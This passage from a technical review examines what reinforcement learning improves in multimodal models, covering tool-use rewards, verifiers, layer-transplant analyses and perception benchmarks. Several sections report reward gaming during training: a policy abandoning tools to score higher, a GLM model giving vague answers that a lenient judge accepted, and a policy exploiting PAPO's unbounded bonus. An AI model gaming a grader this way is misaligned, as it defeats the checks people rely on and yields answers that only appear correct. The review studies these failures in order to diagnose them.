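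This test can't show whether a model overuses code, because nearly every image in it needs repair. A model trained to write code every time would waste computation on ordinary images. Across the project's two tool tasks, using tools took 2.8 times as many tokens as answering directly.

*S1-VL* (ScienceOne AI, 2026), a report on a 32B model for scientific images, shows how hard it is to set the right reward for tool use. The original reward gave a weight of 0.5 to the answer, 0.3 to consistency and 0.2 to efficient tool use. Responses with no tool calls or one call received the full efficiency score, and further calls reduced it. The policy soon stopped using tools. A crop earned nothing extra and could lower the reward, since a judge model checked whether it contained the evidence for the answer.

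The developers replaced the efficiency term with two terms worth 0.1 each. One is a bonus for using a tool at all. The other is highest for a single call and declines along a cosine curve to zero at eight calls. By their formula, the two together pay:

| Tool calls | Reward for tool use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 0.100 |

This stopped the model from avoiding tools, but even eight calls now earn a higher reward than none. A correct answer with sound reasoning earns 0.8 without a tool and up to 1.0 with one call, whether or not the call was needed. The judge might not catch a needless crop either, because a "crop" of the whole image contains all the evidence. The report also says that a wrong answer earns nothing, but its formula doesn't include that rule, so a wrong answer with consistent reasoning and one good crop could earn 0.5.

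*S1-VL* relies on its training examples to discourage unnecessary tool use. Before reinforcement learning, the developers removed image operations that added little from the examples and kept the text reasoning. Without this step, the fine-tuned model used tools when it didn't need them, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 58.4 to 51.4. With this step, reinforcement learning for tool use raised the score on HRBench-4K, a test with very detailed images, from 86.4 to 91.4. Comparing accuracy with and without the tool on the same questions would be the most direct way to find out whether the remaining calls are useful.

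### Generating and editing pictures

Group-relative rewards also work when the output is an image. For the prompt "three red apples", the verifier could be an object detector that counts the apples and checks their colour.

Many image generators don't write tokens. They start from random noise and refine it in steps. In a common type, called a flow model, each step is determined by the one before, but the update rule requires a probability for each step. Flow-GRPO, released in May 2025, therefore adds a little randomness to the steps during training. It raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects, from 63% to 95%. Training on such a reward can produce ugly or repetitive pictures that still score well. Flow-GRPO uses the drift penalty to discourage this, so the penalty is more useful here than in mathematics.

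Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LaViDa-R1*, trained one model to solve mathematics problems, answer questions about images, locate objects and edit pictures. The model represents both text and images as tokens. It starts with every position masked and fills them in over several steps, many at a time. All the tasks share one objective:

$$\mathcal{J}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

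$x_i$ is a prompt and $y_i$ a response. For an SFT example, the weight $A_i$ is 1. For a response the model sampled, $A_i$ is half the GRPO advantage, plus 0.5 if the response was the best in its group. The same formula therefore covers imitation and reinforcement learning. Only the source of the reward changes between tasks: an answer check for questions, IoU for boxes and a learned reward model for edits. The SFT examples also replace the drift penalty, which failed to keep plain GRPO stable on this model.

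The average IoU on LISA-Grounding rose from 26.1 to 36.9 after SFT and to 60.0 after the combined training. The editing score improved less, from 3.81 after SFT to 3.90 after the combined training, on a five-point scale. A GPT-4 judge gave the editing scores, so part of that gain may come from biases that the judge and the reward model share.

Because the model can fill in text in any order, the researchers also placed the correct answer at the end of some responses and let the model write the reasoning before it. Doing this 10% of the time raised the score on MathVista from 57.8 to 58.9, but doing it every time made the score collapse to 4.1. The inserted answer always earns the full reward, even if the reasoning before it is nonsense, so training reinforces the nonsense and penalises the model's own attempts.

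### One weak verifier among many

Training on several tasks in one run exposes the policy to the mistakes of every task's verifier. Zhipu's developers trained GLM-4.1V-Thinking on many kinds of visual problem together, with a judge model checking answers that rules couldn't handle. When the judge was too lenient, the policy learned to give vague answers. It answered one counting question by saying the result was a correct number between 0 and 10, and the judge accepted it.

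The damage also spread to tasks with a sound verifier. In one experiment, the verifier was sound for science and mathematics problems but weak for questions about several images, and performance eventually fell on both. This is probably because all the tasks update the same parameters, so a habit of giving vague answers can carry over from one to another. GRPO does not prevent this, because it scales rewards within each group, so a faulty verifier produces advantages as large as a sound one's.

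Zhipu responded by building a separate verifier for each kind of task and testing each one before using it in training. An average reward over all tasks would hide this kind of failure, because the rising reward on the exploited task can offset falling rewards on the others. Developers who train on a mixture of tasks therefore need to track both reward and test accuracy for each task separately.

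## What the training improves in multimodal models, and what it does not

A model can score higher on questions about images because it reads the images more accurately, reasons better about what they show, or gives its answers in a form the verifier accepts. For example, on a question about the difference between two bars on a chart, the score would rise by the same amount whether the model learned to read the bars' heights correctly, to subtract them instead of adding them, or to put its answer in a box instead of in a sentence.

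### How to tell the sources apart

Researchers separate the three by changing one part of the test and keeping the rest.

| Change to the test | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Replace the picture with a black image | Answers the model can reach from the text alone |
| Replace the picture with a written description | Reasoning, with the seeing already done |
| Ask only about a detail in the picture | Seeing, with little reasoning needed |
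| Grade the same responses with a more tolerant program | The form of the answer |

The form of a model's answers is the easiest thing to check. *ZoomGain* (2026), a benchmark of small visual details, found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored below chance on questions about objects' attributes. Only 1.5% of its answers were unreadable, so their form did not cause the low score. When it chose a wrong answer, it unusually often chose one that models had given after viewing the whole image without enlarging any of it.

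Asking about a detail separately can locate a mistake inside a longer problem. In an example from *Do You See Me* (2025), a model counts seven dots where there are four, and the same miscount makes its answer to the full puzzle wrong. But a correct answer about the detail doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the whole problem. *When Depth Lies* (2026) asked models what they could reach in scenes with mirrors, and linked each question to simpler ones about the same object. GPT-5.4 failed 63.9% of the main questions when it had missed at least one of the simpler ones, and 45.3% when it had answered them all correctly.

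### Taking trained models apart

The most detailed attempt to find out what reinforcement learning changes is Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, which they call a "Frankenstein-style" analysis because it builds new models from parts of others. They studied three published training recipes that start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and apply SFT, then reinforcement learning. They gave each version of the model three scores. The score for vision counts a question only if the model answers it correctly with the picture and wrongly with a black image:

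$$M_{\text{vis}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(i_n,p_n)=y_n\ \text{and}\ f(b_n,p_n)\neq y_n\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer, $i$ the picture, $b$ the black image, $p$ the question and $y$ the correct answer. The score for "vision-to-reasoning alignment" uses mathematics questions with pictures. The model must answer correctly with the picture, and again with a black image plus a written description $d$ of the picture:

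$$M_{\text{v2r}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(i_n,p_n)=y_n\ \text{and}\ f(b_n,d_n,p_n)=y_n\big]$$

The third score is plain accuracy on MATH-500, which has no pictures. The arrows below run from the starting model to the version after SFT and then to the version after reinforcement learning.

| Recipe | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38 → 47 → 42 | 46 → 55 → 61 | 63 → 78 → 78 |
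| MMR1 | 38 → 44 → 50 | 46 → 46 → 54 | 63 → 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 38 → 40 → 35 | 46 → 56 → 59 | 63 → 81 → 88 |

Average accuracy on visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every stage in all three recipes, but reinforcement learning lowered the vision score in two of them. Only the vision-to-reasoning score rose in all three. Text reasoning barely changed during reinforcement learning in the first two recipes, so better mathematics alone probably doesn't explain that rise.

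A lower vision score doesn't necessarily mean the model sees worse, though. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly with the picture, including 20% that it also gets right with a black image, so its vision score is 40. If training improves its guessing, so that it gets 25% right with a black image and still 60% with the picture, the score drops to 35 even though the model sees as well as before.

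Li and colleagues then looked for where the changes occurred. The language model processes each token in 28 successive steps, called layers. They tested which layers use visual information by making pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and swapping the image vectors at a single layer. If the answer changed, later computation still depended on the contents of those vectors. They tested which layers matter for reasoning by skipping one at a time and counting the extra mistakes in mathematics. Recognising objects relied mostly on the early third of the layers, counting and reading text on the early and middle thirds, and mathematics on the late third.

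Both SFT and reinforcement learning changed the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, the changes from reinforcement learning followed fewer independent directions than those from SFT, which suggests a narrower adjustment.

Next, the researchers copied thirds of the reinforcement-learning model into the SFT model, without further training. The table shows the difference in points between five of these hybrids and the SFT model, for OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1 in that order.

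| Layers copied | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | −5, −7, +2 | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| Early and middle | −2, +1, +1 | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early only | −2, +1, −3 | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle only | −3, −3, 0 | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late only | +1, −3, +2 | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |

They conclude that the useful changes lie in the middle and late layers, since copying those layers together raised the reasoning and vision-to-reasoning scores in every recipe. The table supports this only weakly, because copying the early and middle layers worked nearly as well, and almost any transplant raised the vision-to-reasoning score. The scores are also all whole numbers, so they may come from samples of only 100 questions, which would give each a standard error of about 5 points, as large as most of the differences.

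The final experiment repeated reinforcement learning on OpenMMReasoner's SFT model with one third of the layers frozen. Normal training raised vision-to-reasoning from 21 to 29 and text reasoning from 26 to 34. With the late layers frozen, the scores were still 27 and 34, which contradicts the researchers' statement that freezing these layers eliminates the gains. The runs were small, with four rollouts per question on two GPUs. The best-supported finding is that reinforcement learning consistently helped these models use visual information, while its effect on visual perception varied between training recipes.

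### How much misreading costs

If training improves reasoning more than perception, many of the remaining errors should come from misreading the input. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and examined 200 of its mistakes by hand. They attributed 67% to perception, such as assigning a label to the wrong side of a triangle. The rest were faulty logic, arithmetic errors and answers that contradicted the reasoning before them.

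Their remedy, PAPO, encourages the policy to write responses that depend on the picture. The software computes the probability of each response twice, once with the full image and once with 60% of its patches hidden. If $u$ is the first probability divided by the second, the training objective gains a bonus of

$$\gamma\,(u-\ln u-1)$$

where $\gamma$ is a small weight, 0.02 for the 3B model. If hiding the patches cuts the probability of some text from 0.6 to 0.2, $u$ is 3 and the bonus before weighting is 0.90. If the probability doesn't change, the bonus is zero. The policy needs no extra labels or judge model.

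The bonus doesn't depend on whether the model read the picture correctly, and it has no upper limit, so the policy can exploit it. With $\gamma$ at 0.04, the 3B model's average score fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO. The 7B model collapsed even at 0.02 and began writing words unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues prevented this by also penalising high entropy with both the full and the masked image.

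PAPO raised average accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9% for the 3B model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7B model. About 60% of the 7B model's gain came from one benchmark, counting objects in generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper reports gains of 4.4% to 17.5%, but these are relative, and the highest compares PAPO with a DAPO run that had collapsed. A second reading of the mistakes found 30.5% fewer perception errors, so most of the original 134, more than 90, would remain.

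### Longer reasoning and less attention to the picture

A chain of thought might give a model more chances to check the image, but it also gives the model more of its own text to rely on. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with 3B or 7B parameters with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. On five benchmarks that mainly test perception, the reasoning models invented more details than the originals. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse than the originals, and models that had SFT first did worst.

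The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of computation. The reasoning model gave less weight to image tokens and more to the instructions, and this shift grew as the reasoning got longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports the same drop in attention to image tokens relative to the original models.

Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning *increased* attention from the reasoning to the image. The results may be compatible because the comparisons differ. Li's group compared models before and after reinforcement learning, when SFT had already changed them, so SFT may have lowered attention to the image and reinforcement learning may have restored some of it. Attention is only indirect evidence, since a model can attend to the right region and still misread it.

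To test the effect of length more directly, Liu and colleagues changed how long the same model reasoned. In one method, they computed the average difference $d$ between the model's internal states in long and short responses, then added a multiple of it, $\alpha d$, to the internal states as the model wrote. A positive $\alpha$ lengthens the reasoning and a negative one shortens it. Accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, and it peaked at a shorter length on perception questions than on mathematics. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both, so the evidence favours adjusting the length to the task over removing the chain of thought.

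Invented details in a model's reasoning matter because they tend to end up in its answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* found that when the reasoning contained no invented details, the answer almost always contained none either. Its method trains the model against the details it invents when given degraded images and misleading prompts. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes another remedy, Take-along Visual Conditioning, which reintroduces a compressed form of the image at later stages of the reasoning. PAPO uses masked images to address the same problem during training.

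### Questions that don't need the picture

A model can also score well without using the picture if the text reveals the answer. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning needs pictures. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems, replacing every picture with a blank one or a random one from another problem. They tested the trained models on four visual mathematics benchmarks with the correct pictures.

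| Training | 3B average (%) | 7B average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct pictures | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank pictures | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random pictures | 42.5 | 54.2 |

The 3B model made half of its gain, and the 7B model nearly all of its gain, without any useful picture. Learning was possible because the 7B model could answer 9.7% of the geometry problems with blank images. If every problem had that chance of success, 40% of groups of five rollouts would contain at least one correct answer to reinforce. Two other training sets produced similar results. The training seems to draw largely on abilities the language model already had, as with the random rewards that raised Qwen's scores in text.

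MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks, presents the same problems with varying amounts of information in the text. Training on correct pictures raised the 7B model's score by 5.0 points on the version with most of the information in the text, and by 1.7 points on the version with most of it in the picture. When tested with blank pictures, the trained model solved 52.3% of the text-heavy version, compared with 59.8% with the real pictures. On MathVision, the untrained 3B model scored slightly higher with the pictures removed, so this benchmark is an even poorer test of how well a weak model uses pictures.

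Not every benchmark has this flaw. In a pilot of 100 illustrated puzzles, *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found that withholding the images lowered models' scores by 24 to 35 points.

In *SimpleOCR*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) moved the question from the text prompt into the image, underneath the picture. The prompt kept only a general instruction, such as to answer the question in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads printed text well, but the change lowered its score by 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks and by 12.7 on the worst-affected one. Peng's group takes the drop as a sign that the model neglects text in images when it has an easier source, though part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar layout.

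They then trained the model with GRPO on 8,500 problems, each with its question drawn into the image in a random font, colour and size, and tested it in the ordinary format.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Familiar benchmarks (%) | New benchmarks (%) | ChartQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.6 | 49.9 | 79.8 |
| GRPO, ordinary format | 53.1 | 51.2 | 79.5 |
| GRPO, question in the image | 52.9 | 52.6 | 81.6 |

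Ordinary training did not improve chart reading, while the new format, in which the model reads the question from the image, added about two points. The format's advantage on new benchmarks was 1.4 points, which Peng and colleagues report as a relative gain of 2.7%, and it had no advantage on familiar ones. The format makes the model read the question from the image but doesn't make it use the diagram above the question. If the question's wording gives the answer away, the model can still answer without the diagram. This may be why the format helped on charts but not on Geometry3K, where the score fell by 0.9 points.

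### Where current models still fail

Most of these experiments used small models from 2025, but perception also causes many failures in much stronger ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. In one question, the model sees several coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

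Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks, as expected if the mistake comes before the reasoning starts. The 73% doesn't estimate how often models misread everyday pictures, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed. The figure also depends on how many of the questions test perception.

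The gap between people and models is much larger on tasks that require looking over a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 tasks at its highest reasoning setting, while three people averaged 96.1%. But in *FlowBench* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly judged whether objects were within a given distance 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people, though the model and the people answered different sets of questions. Vision in current models is therefore uneven rather than uniformly poor. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise found that no model led on all 21 of the visual abilities it tested, and that eight models all failed the same 16% of questions in three attempts.

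Multimodal models also still make reasoning mistakes. *TuringSpace* (2026) sorted 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, counting a failure as perceptual if the first decisive error was a misread image. In 39 of them, the model read the layout correctly but tested a simpler property than the question asked about. Asked what a rabbit could hide behind, for example, it picked large objects without checking the space behind them.

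### When reinforcement learning does improve seeing

The results are better when the answer itself depends on perception. A model that has to draw a box around an object earns little reward for reasoning well about the wrong place. In *VLM-R1*, reinforcement learning improved performance on objects that a question only implies, while SFT reduced it. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks better than imitation does, though a different SFT recipe might have narrowed the gap.

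The VisualThinker run with a frozen language model gives more direct evidence that training can improve vision. Training could change only the parts that process the image, and the model could already answer in the right format, so its gain most likely came from better visual processing. MMR1's vision score also rose in the Frankenstein-style analysis, which suggests a similar improvement.

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improves the image encoder more than SFT does. But it used preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, so its result may not apply when the reward depends only on the final answer.

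Almost all the controlled evidence, for and against, comes from Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 is the main exception in size. Better perception could plausibly explain its improvement in reading scientific charts, but Moonshot published no run with blank or mismatched images that would separate this from better reasoning. The result of such a run is hard to predict from the small models. In Zhang and Peng's experiments, correct images made less difference for the 7B model than for the 3B, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.
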